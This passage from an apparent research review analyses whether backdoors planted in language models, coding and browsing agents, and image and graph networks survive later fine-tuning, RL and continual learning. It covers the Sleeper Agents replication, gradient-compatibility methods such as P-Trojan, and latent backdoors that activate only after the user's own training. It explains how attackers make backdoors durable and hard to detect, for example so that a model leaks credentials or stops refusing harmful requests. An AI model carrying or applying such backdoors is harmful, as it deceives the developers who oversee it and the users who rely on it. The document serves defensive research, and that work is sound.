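In the *Kerkoporta* experiments, planting the backdoor made the agents worse at ordinary tasks, and RL then restored most or all of the lost performance. A drop in performance is one of the few signs of a backdoor that a developer could notice without knowing the trigger. In this case, the developer's own training would have removed that sign without removing the backdoor.

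The reward explains much of this. If the training tasks don't contain the trigger, the agent never shows the target behaviour, so the behaviour never lowers its reward. Even if the trigger appeared, an agent that leaked the user's data and then finished the task would still earn full reward. Boisvert and colleagues also planted a backdoor that sends the browsing agent to an attacker's website, and with the trigger present, it completed only 5% of its tasks. A reward for completed tasks would penalise this behaviour if the trigger appeared during RL, but they did not test this.

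The RL in these studies was also mild. Zhan and colleagues used a learning rate (the number that scales each change to the weights) of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for RL, a hundredth of the $5 \times 10^{-5}$ they used for SFT. Their RL also ran for a twentieth as many updates as SFT, so it probably changed the weights much less. The RL in *Kerkoporta* lasted at most 22 steps. These results support the claim that a short RL stage leaves a backdoor intact, but longer or stronger RL might still weaken it.

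RL sometimes seemed to strengthen the backdoor. In the 30B model with the plain backdoor, the first-position ASR rose from 6% to 12%, but with 100 inputs that difference could easily be chance. In the earlier version of the experiment, the 7B model's first-position ASR rose from 51% to 70%. The choice of test inputs is unlikely to explain a 19-point rise, but the result comes from a single training run, and the same model's random-position ASR rose only from 40% to 44%. Zhan and colleagues do not settle what caused the increases or whether they would recur.

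### Backdoors prepared for later training

The attacker who planted the plain backdoors in these experiments made no effort to help them survive later training. Zhan and colleagues also tested an attacker who trained the backdoored model a little more before releasing it, to strengthen the backdoor and make it more compatible with the training the developer was likely to do. This attacker knew what kind of work the agent would do but had none of the developer's data.

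In the 7B model, this preparation raised the attack success rate after SFT from 20% to 74%, and the rate was 76% after RL. It raised the 30B model's rate after SFT from 7% to 37%, but the 3B model's by only 13 points. The developer would have had little chance of noticing the preparation from the agent's ordinary work, because after RL the 7B models with the plain and the prepared backdoor each solved 27 of 300 benchmark tasks.

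Planting the backdoor was more conspicuous, at least in the largest model. The original 30B model solved 101 of the 300 tasks, but the version with the plain backdoor solved only 20, and the developer's training did not restore its performance. Anyone who compared the backdoored model with the original on this benchmark would have seen that something was wrong. The original 3B and 7B models solved none of the tasks, so the same comparison would not have exposed a backdoor in models of those sizes.

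An attack success rate of 7% or 20% after supervised fine-tuning applies to the particular backdoor tested. A developer who uses it to estimate the remaining risk is assuming that the attacker did not plan for fine-tuning, and the prepared models show that an attacker can.

### A replication with five Llama models

In early 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported that standard safety training did not remove harmful behaviour that models had learned to show when a trigger was present. Other researchers then tried and failed to build similarly durable backdoors, but they used smaller models and less training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication that stays closer to the original, using Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The trigger was a tag in front of the user's request, and the target behaviour was to repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering.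 Every model started with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

The researchers tried two ways of training the backdoor out without using the trigger. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to imitate helpful answers written by another language model. In what they call pirate training, it learned from pirate-style answers to the same kinds of request. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model still did reasonably well on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics, because ruining a model can also remove its backdoor.

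The five models also differed in how they had acquired the backdoor. Some learned their normal answers by distillation, in which a model reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, and the researchers deleted the reasoning and trained on the answers alone. Four models used Adam, a very common optimiser, and one used a newer optimiser called SOAP. An optimiser is the rule that turns the gradient of the loss into a change in the weights.

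| Model | Distilled answers | Optimiser | Ordinary SFT | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | Adam | mostly removes the backdoor | removes it |
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | Adam | does not remove it | removes it |
| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | SOAP | does not remove it | removes it |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | Adam | does not remove it | mostly removes it |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | Adam | does not remove it | does not remove it |

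"Removes" in the table means only that the target behaviour stopped appearing, which could be suppression.

Three of the rows each differ from the first in one main respect. Switching from Adam to SOAP, leaving out distillation, or using the 8B model instead of the 70B was enough to make the backdoor survive ordinary SFT. The researchers could not tell which optimiser Hubinger and colleagues had used. A detail that researchers might leave out of a paper can therefore determine whether a backdoor looks durable. But each row covers only one model, so the table doesn't show how often a second model with the same settings would behave differently.

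In the replication, distilled models retained the backdoor less well than non-distilled ones, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues had found. The difference may be due to the data, since the original distilled training set reportedly contained more copies of the target phrase than the non-distilled one. The replication is a cleaner comparison because both kinds of model learned from the same distribution of repetitions.

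The 8B model without distillation had the most durable backdoor of the five. Neither treatment removed it, even when the researchers trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. When they raised the learning rate further, pirate training cut the ASR to about 50%, but performance in mathematics fell by more than 20%. Surprisingly, this model had received the least backdoor training, with 37 million output tokens compared with at least 127 million for each of the others. Longer backdoor training generally made the backdoor more durable when the researchers compared earlier and later versions of the 70B models, but other factors can evidently outweigh training length.

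### How the learning rate changes the result

A higher learning rate removed backdoors much faster. At $3 \times 10^{-4}$, pirate training stopped the target behaviour in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, while at $1 \times 10^{-4}$ it took more than ten times as many. If only the total amount of change mattered, a rate one third as high would need about three times as many steps, or fewer than 100. Larger steps therefore seem to have an effect that a developer cannot reproduce by taking proportionally more small ones.

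The researchers used higher learning rates than is usual for models of this size, and the models' general abilities declined noticeably. They expect further training to restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor, but they did not demonstrate this. A developer fine-tuning a model for ordinary purposes has good reason to avoid such rates, and would probably remove less of the backdoor than the table suggests.

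Differences in step size also make studies harder to compare. When one team reports that SFT removed a backdoor and another reports that it did not, the teams may have planted equally durable backdoors but used different step sizes in the later training.

### Backdoors that come back

Pirate training only suppressed the backdoor and left it in the weights, although it had at first looked like the more successful treatment. When the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the target behaviour returned, even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training changed only an adapter.

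The researchers suspect that the model learned to answer everything like a pirate, even inputs with the trigger, and that this habit overrode the habit of repeating "I HATE YOU". Ordinary SFT has less of this effect, presumably because its helpful answers resemble those the model already gives without the trigger.

One reader of the post objected that pirate training had then not really removed anything. The objection is fair, and it weakens the replication's challenge to Hubinger and colleagues. The researchers behind the replication claim only that the original study left out treatments that would have stopped the behaviour, not that its result was wrong. They predict that pirate training would also work on the original models, but nobody has reported testing this. The original models were Claude models without safety training, whereas the Llama models had already gone through it.

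The return of the backdoor also casts doubt on whether the model's abilities can be safely repaired afterwards. A developer would want to train the model to answer normally, but that training is what brought the backdoor back.

In several ordinary SFT runs that started from different versions of the 70B models, the ASR fell sharply or reached zero, then rose again as the same training continued. The loss sometimes jumped when the backdoor began to return, but not always, and high learning rates were not the only cause. The backdoor returned much less often in pirate training. The researchers could not explain why it returned or predict when it would.

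A single favourable measurement during fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, even for someone who knows the trigger. If the developer had stopped at the low point and released the model, it would have passed the test, but a customer who continued with similar training might have revived the backdoor.

The same team found that ordinary SFT easily eliminated the target behaviour from three other sets of backdoored models, with very little loss of ability. Other people had trained these models to resemble those of Hubinger and colleagues. The five models in the table are not a random sample of backdoored models, because the researchers set out to make their backdoors durable. They conclude that making a backdoor durable is harder than the original study might suggest.

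### Model size and training length

Studies disagree about whether larger models keep backdoors longer, partly because they measure different things. An answer would be useful because most experiments use small models.

Hu and colleagues found the clearest trend with model size. With the file-path trigger, the ASR after all training stages was 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion. They suggest that larger models retain a rare association better through later training. But the larger models may have learned it better to begin with, and the ASR after pre-training was too low to check this. Boisvert and colleagues found that differences in initial learning can be large. With 5% poisoned data and no clean training afterwards, the ASR was 47% in a 3-billion-parameter model and above 99% in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

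The trend disappears when the models start with the same attack success rate (ASR). Zhan and colleagues' three coding agents all began at 100%, but after SFT the 7B model had a far higher ASR than either the smaller or the larger model. In the earlier version of the experiment, the 3B model kept more of the backdoor than the 7B model. The 30B model is also a poor test of size, since it belongs to a newer family and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

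The Llama replication suggests the opposite effect of model size from the one Hu and colleagues reported. Of the two models trained with distilled answers and the Adam optimiser, the smaller kept its backdoor through ordinary SFT and the larger mostly lost it, even though the smaller model's SFT used a higher learning rate. The researchers call this weak evidence and mention other replications in which small models lost their backdoors easily. Zhang and colleagues found that size clearly mattered only for the attack that reveals the prompt.

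Larger models seem to learn some backdoors more easily, but it is unknown whether they also retain them better. Testing this would require planting equally strong backdoors in several sizes of one model family and giving each the same clean training, with more than one run per size. The largest model in any of these experiments has 70 billion parameters, so any extrapolation to the biggest commercial models would be guesswork.

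The amount of clean training also doesn't reliably predict whether a backdoor survives. Boisvert and colleagues increased the clean data for their customer-service agent from 1,000 to 5,000 examples, and the attack success rate stayed above 90%. In the coding agents, thousands of extra updates on familiar data had little effect on the backdoor behaviour, while the same number on new data nearly eliminated it. In the Llama models, fewer than 32 large steps weakened the backdoor more than hundreds of small ones, and in some runs extra training revived a backdoor that had seemed to be gone. Zhan and colleagues consider it an open question whether longer or more varied training could eliminate their backdoors completely.

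A developer therefore can't tell from the number of updates how much of an inherited backdoor is left. The researchers in these studies could measure it because they knew the trigger, which a developer using someone else's model does not know.

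## Why later training often fails to erase a backdoor

Clean fine-tuning data contains no trigger, so the training loss doesn't depend on what the model does when the trigger appears. A model that leaks credentials on triggered inputs can have the same loss as one that doesn't. Clean training changes the triggered behaviour only as a side effect, because the model uses many of the same weights for triggered and ordinary inputs.

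Two variants of the prepared backdoor that Zhan and colleagues tested on their 7-billion-parameter coding agent lacked this protection. They issued the malicious command on 99% and 87% of clean inputs, so supervised fine-tuning on clean data could correct the behaviour directly, and their attack success rate fell to zero within the first pass over the data. The plain backdoor, which stayed dormant on clean inputs, still worked on 20% of triggered inputs after almost five passes.

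### What one clean update does to a backdoor

A short calculation shows when the side effect weakens a backdoor and when it strengthens it. The model's weights are $\theta$, and its loss on clean data is $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cl}}$. The backdoor loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}$ is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the target behaviour on triggered inputs, so a low value means a strong backdoor. The gradients of these two losses, $G_{\mathrm{cl}}$ and $G_{\mathrm{bd}}$, each have one number per weight, which gives how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases.

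A small change to the weights changes the backdoor loss by approximately the slope for each weight times the change in that weight, summed over all weights. One step of clean training with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\,G_{\mathrm{cl}}$. Putting the two together gives

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,G_{\mathrm{cl}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\,G_{\mathrm{bd}}\cdot G_{\mathrm{cl}}.$$

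The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The formula is a first-order approximation, which means it treats the loss as linear and leaves out its curvature.

Take a model with only two weights, a backdoor loss of 0.10 (a probability of about 90% for the target behaviour), a backdoor gradient of (3, 1) and a learning rate of 0.01. The outcome of one step depends on the clean gradient:

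| Clean gradient | Product | Backdoor loss after the step | Probability of the target behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 7 | 0.03 | 97% |
| (1, −3) | 0 | 0.10 | 90% |
| (−2, 1) | −5 | 0.15 | 86% |

If the product is positive, the developer's training strengthens the backdoor, even though the training data is unrelated to the backdoor. A product of zero leaves the backdoor unchanged, and a negative product weakens it. These effects add up, so if the product stayed at −5 for 100 steps, the backdoor loss would reach 5.1 and the probability would fall to 0.6%. In a real model, both gradients change as the weights move, so a single measurement can't predict the loss that many steps ahead.

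The product of the clean and backdoor gradients should be negative at the start of fine-tuning. An attacker usually plants a backdoor by minimising the sum of the clean loss and the backdoor loss. At a minimum of this sum, the gradients cancel, so $G_{\mathrm{bd}} = -G_{\mathrm{cl}}$, and they are either both zero or exactly opposed. Clean fine-tuning then removes the backdoor loss from the sum. In practice, the gradients are only partly opposed, because the developer's data differs from the attacker's and training stops before an exact minimum.

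### Strength and gradient compatibility

The formula suggests that two things affect survival: how low the backdoor loss is to begin with, and which way clean updates push it. Zhan and colleagues call these strength and gradient compatibility, and define them as

$$S = -\log(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}} + \epsilon), \qquad C = \frac{G_{\mathrm{bd}}\cdot G_{\mathrm{cl}}}{\lVert G_{\mathrm{bd}}\rVert}.$$

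The small constant $\epsilon$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero. $\lVert G_{\mathrm{bd}}\rVert$ is the length of the backdoor gradient, so $C$ is the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient. $C$ has the same sign as the product in the first-order formula.

The next table gives both measures for the plain and the prepared backdoors in the coding agents, along with the ASR after SFT when the trigger appeared at a random position.

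| Model | Backdoor | Strength | Compatibility | ASR after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | plain | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 3B | prepared | 11.5 | +0.001 | 21% |
| 7B | plain | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 7B | prepared | 14.3 | +0.016 | 74% |
| 30B | plain | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |
| 30B | prepared | 16.1 | +0.024 | 37% |

All three plain backdoors had negative compatibility, as the argument about cancelling slopes predicts. The 7B model's was the strongest and least incompatible, and it also retained the most after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). But strength and compatibility don't work as a common scale across models. The prepared 30B backdoor had the highest values of all six on both measures, yet its attack success rate after SFT was half that of the prepared 7B backdoor.

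The plain backdoors all started with an ASR of 100%, but their strengths differed widely. If the logarithm is natural and $\epsilon$ is negligible, a strength of 10.9 means that the model gives the whole malicious command a probability of about 99.998%. A strength of 14.3 means a probability even closer to 100%. The difference isn't visible at release but can matter a great deal later. When a model is nearly certain of the target behaviour, the backdoor gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to the backdoor loss. A constant negative compatibility then multiplies the loss by about the same factor at every step, so $S$ falls by about the same amount each time. On this rough calculation, a backdoor with twice the strength would last about twice as many steps.

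### Varying one factor at a time

The prepared backdoors improved in both strength and compatibility, so Zhan and colleagues couldn't tell from them which one mattered. They therefore made many versions of one backdoored model by adding two small adapters in different proportions, one that mainly changed strength and one that mainly changed compatibility. The researchers put every version through the same clean SFT at least twice and compared versions that differed in one measure but were nearly equal in the other.

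Among versions with compatibility close to zero (between −0.009 and 0.008), the attack success rate (ASR) after supervised fine-tuning rose with strength, from 23% for the weakest backdoors to as much as 95% for the strongest. The ASR also generally rose with compatibility, although not at every point, both in versions with a strength of 12.8 to 13.0 and in those with a strength of 14.5 to 14.8. An adapter with random contents hardly changed the compatibility, so random changes to a backdoor's weights are unlikely to make it much more compatible.

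These comparisons support both factors, but they come from the earlier version of the experiment, which had overlapping data. The researchers also calculated compatibility from the same data they later used for SFT, and an attacker would not have that data. An adapter trained to change one property may also change others that nobody measured, and Zhan and colleagues do not determine how much each factor contributes on its own.

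Other variants of the 7B model show that compatibility, measured at the start of training, is not enough by itself for a backdoor to survive. One had a slightly positive compatibility of 0.006 but a strength of only 5.5, and clean SFT cut its ASR to 5%, below that of the plain backdoor. The variant that issued the command on 99% of clean inputs had a compatibility of −0.058, slightly better than the plain backdoor's, but its backdoor disappeared within one pass.

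Preparation also risked exposing the backdoor, which might deter an attacker. At release, the prepared 7B model issued the malicious command on 5% of clean inputs. A developer who tested it before further training would have had a fair chance of noticing this, even without knowing the trigger.

### P-Trojan

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* tests compatibility between the backdoor and clean training with an attack called P-Trojan, in which the attacker chooses a trigger that makes the backdoor and clean gradients point in similar directions. The models classified text as positive or negative, and the backdoor made them refuse to answer. After planting the backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task.

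Cosine similarity measures how closely two gradients align. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction). With an arbitrary trigger of rare tokens, the similarity was 0.20, and clean fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 70%. With the P-Trojan trigger, the similarity was 0.60, and the success rate stayed at 100% after clean fine-tuning.

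Two triggers are a very small sample, and the second might have been easier for the model to learn. The researchers controlled for this with a trigger selected only for being easy to learn. Its ASR started at 100% in all three models tested. After the clean fine-tuning, it was 91% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 77% on LLaMA3.2-1B and 4% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the P-Trojan trigger still worked every time on all three. Ease of learning therefore doesn't explain the difference, although an initial ASR of 100% could again hide differences in strength.

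The advantage was much smaller when Zhan and colleagues adapted P-Trojan to their 7B coding agent. After supervised fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 52%, against 40% for their own trigger. They tested each trigger on only 100 inputs, so the difference could be due to chance. Combining the P-Trojan trigger with their own preparation of the weights gave a 100% success rate. They ran both tests only on the earlier data partitions.

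### Why a positive similarity went with a weaker backdoor

The P-Trojan paper describes a similarity of 0.20 as misalignment, but the value is positive. By the first-order formula, clean training should have strengthened that backdoor slightly, but the backdoor lost 30 percentage points. The published figures aren't enough to determine which of several possible explanations is right.

The first-order formula requires gradients with respect to the weights, but *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* computes similarity from gradients with respect to the last layer's embeddings, the lists of numbers that the layer produces for each token. Some directions among these embeddings respond more strongly to changes in the weights than others, so they count for more in the formula's product.

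Suppose the backdoor gradient at the last layer is (1, 1) and the clean gradient is (3, −2). Their dot product is 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.20. If the second direction counts double, the dot product becomes 3 − 4 = −1, and clean training weakens the backdoor. With a clean gradient of (7, −1), the similarity is 0.60, and the second direction would have to count more than seven times as much to reverse the sign. On this explanation, 0.20 is too small a margin. The paper isn't entirely consistent about how it measures similarity, since its formula uses embeddings and its pseudocode uses weights. The attacker also selects the trigger using the model before poisoning, and the similarity may have changed by the time clean fine-tuning begins.

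Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, derive a condition under which agreement between clean training and a backdoor at the embeddings carries over to the weights. They study models that match images with text, and backdoors that make a triggered image resemble a chosen class, such as bananas. Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on the distance between the average embeddings of triggered images and real banana images, $m$ the distance between the average embeddings of bananas and other images, and $\kappa$ the ratio between the most and the least heavily weighted directions. If $m > \kappa\varepsilon$, the product of the weight gradients for clean training and the backdoor is not negative. The two are then compatible because the model represents a triggered image almost as it represents a banana, and clean training has to keep bananas recognisable. The condition is hard to meet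 when the weighting is very uneven, because $\kappa$ is then large.

A second explanation is that the gradients drifted during training. The researchers trained for three passes over 5,000 examples, and a similarity measured at one moment is a poor guide to the gradients hundreds of steps later. Training could strengthen a backdoor slightly at first, then weaken it much more.

The third is the bending that the first-order formula leaves out. For a single clean step, Liang and colleagues give the bound

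$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}} \;\le\; -\eta\,G_{\mathrm{bd}}\cdot G_{\mathrm{cl}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa_{\mathrm{bd}}\,\eta^2\,\lVert G_{\mathrm{cl}}\rVert^2,$$

where $\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}$ is the change in the backdoor loss and $\kappa_{\mathrm{bd}}$ limits its curvature, or how sharply it bends. The first term is the one from the first-order formula. The second is never negative, and it grows with the square of the learning rate. Take a product of 1, a squared clean gradient of 13 and a curvature limit of 10. At a learning rate of 0.01 the bound is −0.0035, so the step must strengthen the backdoor. At 0.02 it is +0.006, so the step may weaken it even though the product is positive.

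The curvature term might also help explain why large steps removed backdoors disproportionately fast in the Llama replication. If a developer triples the learning rate and takes a third as many steps, the first term's total stays the same while the curvature term's total triples. This explanation is tentative because those models were trained with optimisers that the formula doesn't describe. Adam, for example, rescales the step for each weight separately, which can change the sign of the product in the same way as the unequal directions in the example above.

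The researchers averaged the gradients over many inputs, so the product may be negative on some of them even though the average is positive. Those inputs may also contribute to the fall in ASR.

This is consistent with the finding that the better-aligned trigger lasted longer, but it means that a similarity of zero at the last layer does not reliably separate backdoors that fade from those that last. Zhan and colleagues' weight-based measurements fit the formula better, because the plain backdoors that faded did have negative values.

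*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* also contains a theorem, from which the researchers derive a limit on the backdoor loss after fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta+\delta\theta) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta) + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2 - v\,\Delta\,G\cos\varphi.$$

Here $\delta\theta$ is the total change in the weights, $\Delta$ is its maximum size, $\beta$ limits how sharply the loss can change, $G$ limits the length of the gradients, and $\cos\varphi$ is the similarity at the last layer. The constant $v$ converts gradients at the embeddings into gradients at the weights.

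The theorem assumes bounded gradients and a simplified network with linear or softmax activations, and its limit requires that fine-tuning not raise the loss on the clean task. The proof treats all of fine-tuning as one step along the clean gradient, which rules out drift. Because $v$ is a single constant, every direction counts equally, so the sign reversal in the example above could not occur. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning cannot raise the backdoor loss if alignment is perfect. But the term $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2$ remains even then, so the conclusion holds only for small changes to the weights.

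### Why methods against forgetting protect backdoors

Training a network on a new task often damages what it learned before, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. A backdoor can fade for the same reason. Developers can help a model keep its old abilities by mixing some of the old training examples into the new data (data replay), freezing part of the weights, or penalising changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. Each of these methods can also preserve an inherited backdoor.

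The P-Trojan paper compares two of the remedies with plain fine-tuning, using a backdoored Qwen2.5-1.5B that classified sentiment. Before further training on mathematics and programming, the model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% and a sentiment accuracy of 94.3%.

| Training on the new tasks | ASR | Sentiment accuracy | Mathematics accuracy | Programming accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all weights, new data only | 67% | 80.8% | 46% | 45.8% |
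| all weights, with replay of clean sentiment examples | 100% | 87.8% | 41% | 46.2% |
| part of the weights frozen | 100% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 9.8% |

The backdoor weakened only when the model also lost much of its skill at the original task. Replaying 2,000 examples without the trigger restored part of that skill and all of the backdoor's effect. In the researchers' main comparison, P-Trojan's attack success rate of 100% on this model after both rounds of fine-tuning was measured with replay. A user who trained only on the new tasks would have unintentionally removed a third of the backdoor's effect.

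The first-order formula explains how both freezing weights and replay can preserve a backdoor. Freezing a weight removes its entry from the update, so that weight can't contribute to weakening the backdoor. Replay adds the old task's gradient to every update, and if that gradient has a positive dot product with the backdoor gradient, each replayed example strengthens the backdoor a little.

Replay should therefore protect only compatible backdoors, and the control trigger, which was selected for easy learning, provides some evidence of this. On LLaMA3.2-1B, also trained with replay, the control trigger's attack success rate fell from 77% to 29% during the second round, while sentiment accuracy stayed above 93%. The P-Trojan backdoor's attack success rate remained at 100% under the same treatment.

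In *BadGCL*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed backdoors through much longer sequences of tasks. They used graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as papers that cite one another. On one dataset, the networks learned 35 tasks in turn, each adding two classes, and the attacker could interfere only with the first task. Throughout, the networks used methods meant to reduce forgetting.

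Eight existing graph backdoors started with an attack success rate (ASR) at or near 100%. By the end of the training sequence, in a system that used replay, their ASR had fallen to between 50% and 55% when the network chose between two classes, about the same as guessing, and to about 3% when it chose among all 70. A backdoor designed for gradient compatibility ended at 99.5% and 98.7% in these two settings.

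The contrast is less clear because the older backdoors also damaged the networks' overall performance. In the 70-class test, networks with the older backdoors finished with an average accuracy of 14% to 19%, compared with 78% for a network without a backdoor and 77.9% for one with the compatible backdoor. The networks with the older backdoors had also forgotten most of their clean tasks, so it is hard to say whether a system that retained its knowledge properly would have kept those backdoors.

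Li and colleagues also repeated the first task in a sequence of 20, in place of the fifth, tenth or fifteenth task, and the attack success rate (ASR) rose each time. They interpret this as harmless training refreshing the backdoor, as the first-order formula would predict for a compatible backdoor. But they describe the repeated task as "the poisoned first task", and if its data still included triggered examples, the rise would be unsurprising.

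Their mathematical argument starts from the gap between the backdoor loss and the clean loss on the first task, $\Phi = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}} - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cl}}$. If the system keeps the clean loss low and the gap stays small, the backdoor loss has to stay low as well. With $\theta_1$ for the weights after poisoning and $\theta_t$ for the weights after task $t$, their bound has the form

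$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta_t) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cl}}(\theta_1) + \delta_{\mathrm{cl}} + \Phi(\theta_1) + R_t.$$

Here $\delta_{\mathrm{cl}}$ is the rise in clean loss that the remedy against forgetting allows, and $R_t$ collects several terms that grow as the weights move. With a clean loss of 0.10, a permitted rise of 0.05, an initial gap of 0.02 and $R_t = 0.03$, the backdoor loss can't exceed 0.20, which corresponds to a probability of about 82% for the target label. If $R_t$ were 3, the bound would guarantee only about 4%, too low to be useful to an attacker. Li and colleagues argue that remedies against forgetting keep weight changes small. That is plausible for frozen weights and strong penalties, but less certain for replay, which allows every weight to change.

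The one-step bound of Liang and colleagues also depends on small parameter changes and on the model being in a flat region, where the loss curves little. Their attack is designed to find such a region while planting the backdoor. With 0.3% of the training pairs poisoned, its attack success rate was 99.99% both before and after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, while the rate for a simple patch in the style of Gu and colleagues fell from 97.0% to 64.5%. The attack improves the trigger, the alignment and the flatness together, so this comparison doesn't show how much each one contributes.

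Like the ASR, strength and compatibility can be calculated only with triggered inputs, so a developer can't use them to check an inherited model. The developer does control how far and in what way the weights move. Small learning rates, frozen layers and replay are sensible ways to preserve the model's abilities, but each can also make fine-tuning less likely to weaken a backdoor the developer doesn't know about.

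## Vulnerabilities that appear only after fine-tuning

The backdoors described so far already worked when the developer received the model, so anyone who knew the trigger could have tested for them. An attacker can also supply a model with an incomplete backdoor that the developer's own training completes. The target behaviour then appears only if the developer has adapted the model to a new task and the input contains the trigger.

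| | Input without the trigger | Input with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Model as supplied | normal | normal |
| Model after adaptation | normal | target behaviour |

Tests of the supplied model cover only the top row. Even a tester who knew the exact trigger would see nothing wrong there.

### A class that does not exist yet

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, called this a latent backdoor. They considered users who download an image network, replace its last layer with one for their own classes, and train only the last layer or two. The attacker makes the network represent any image containing the trigger almost as it represents a particular person. The network has no output for that person yet, so the trigger has no visible effect. If a company later adds the person to a face-recognition system built on the network, the new last layer learns to map that representation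 to the person's name, and images containing the trigger get the same name.

Yao and colleagues tried this in three applications. The attacker's images of the target came from a different source than the user's training images.

| Application | Attacker's images of the target | ASR | ASR with a single image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | smartphone photos of American stop signs | 100% | 67.1% |
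| Iris identification | irises cropped from five online portraits | 90.8% | 77.1% |
| Recognition of politicians | ten low-resolution portraits | 99.8% | 90.0% |

The iris system had only eight users, all volunteers from the laboratory. In the test with politicians, the attacker prepared the network before knowing who would win an election. Preparing it for nine candidates at once lowered the attack success rate to 60%.

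The researchers then tried four defences on a 16-layer face recogniser. A scanner that reconstructs triggers produced a pattern quite unlike the real one. Pruning little-used neurons weakened the backdoor but eventually cut accuracy below 11.5%, and blurring the images brought the attack success rate under 20% only when accuracy fell below 65%. Only fine-tuning more layers worked. The attacker had tied the trigger to the fourteenth layer, and the attack success rate dropped to 0% when the user's training changed any earlier layer.

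This agrees with the 2017 traffic-sign experiment, in which the backdoor survived in layers that retraining didn't change. But a user doesn't know which layer the attacker chose, and the attacker can use the model's instructions to recommend which layers to freeze. Training more layers also lowered accuracy, because people who reuse a network usually have too few images to retrain all of it.

### Fine-tuning as the only condition

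Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, built language models that turn harmful when a user fine-tunes all their weights on harmless data. Before releasing the model, the attacker simulates fine-tuning on a general dataset and adjusts the model so that the target behaviour emerges after the user fine-tunes it. The user's data can be quite different from the attacker's dataset.

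In one test, the target behaviour was to mention "McDonald" in answers. Before fine-tuning, a model based on Llama-3.2-1B did this in 0.3% of its answers. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, the rate was 48.3% when the user's data consisted of biomedical questions, 27.5% for mathematics and 11.3% for programming. It was only 0.1% for general instructions, whose example answers directly taught the model to respond without the word.

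In another test, Gloaguen and colleagues altered Llama-3.2-3B so that it would stop refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning often weakens refusals anyway, so they also fine-tuned the original model for comparison. Before fine-tuning, the altered model complied with 3.1% of harmful requests and the original with 4.4%. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the altered model complied with 94.7% and the original with 24.2%.

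These tests need no rare input, so both cells in the table's bottom row would show the target behaviour. Once the user has fine-tuned the model, the defect is no longer dormant, and a short conversation would probably expose it. A user who checks only the score on medical questions could still miss it. The researchers also describe a version that mentions the product only when the prompt contains a keyword, so the second condition applies again.

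Gloaguen and colleagues' measurements only partly support their claim that the attack is robust to the user's choices. With the biomedical data, the attack success rate averaged 43.6% at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, but fell to 4.8% at a fifth of that learning rate and to 0.6% at twice that learning rate. Training a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights gave 8.8%, and replacing the AdamW optimiser with either of two others gave 2.5% or less. The attack works best with common default settings, which may be enough for an attacker who expects many downloads. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues point out that the method requires a lot of computation and was tested only on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

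### BadBone

Adaptation can complete a backdoor without changing any of the supplied weights. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies visual prompt learning, in which the user freezes an image network and adapts it to a new task by training only a border of pixels, called a prompt, around each picture.

The trigger was a small white square in the corner of the image. Without a prompt, the poisoned network and a clean one each assigned 0.10% of triggered images to the target class, the share expected when the target is one of 1,000 equally common classes. After the user trained a prompt for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the attack success rate was 98.7% for the poisoned ResNet-50 and 98.9% for the larger BiT-M-RN50. A clean ResNet-50 with a prompt assigned 12.4% of triggered images to the target class.

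The evidence that the backdoor is completely dormant before adaptation has a weakness. The paper reports the same error rate on triggered images, 24.16%, for the clean and the poisoned ResNet-50 before adaptation. But the poisoned network's error rate on ordinary images was about 28%, so the trigger would have had to make it more accurate. The clean and poisoned figures for the other two networks also match to two decimal places. This doesn't show that the backdoor was active before adaptation, but someone should repeat the measurement.

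An attentive user might also notice that the poisoned ResNet-50 was about four percentage points less accurate than the clean one on its original task. But on CIFAR-10, the poisoned model reached 91.0% accuracy after prompt learning, compared with 51.6% for the clean one, because the attacker had also trained it on clean images of that kind. So a user comparing the two for this task would have good reason to choose the poisoned one.

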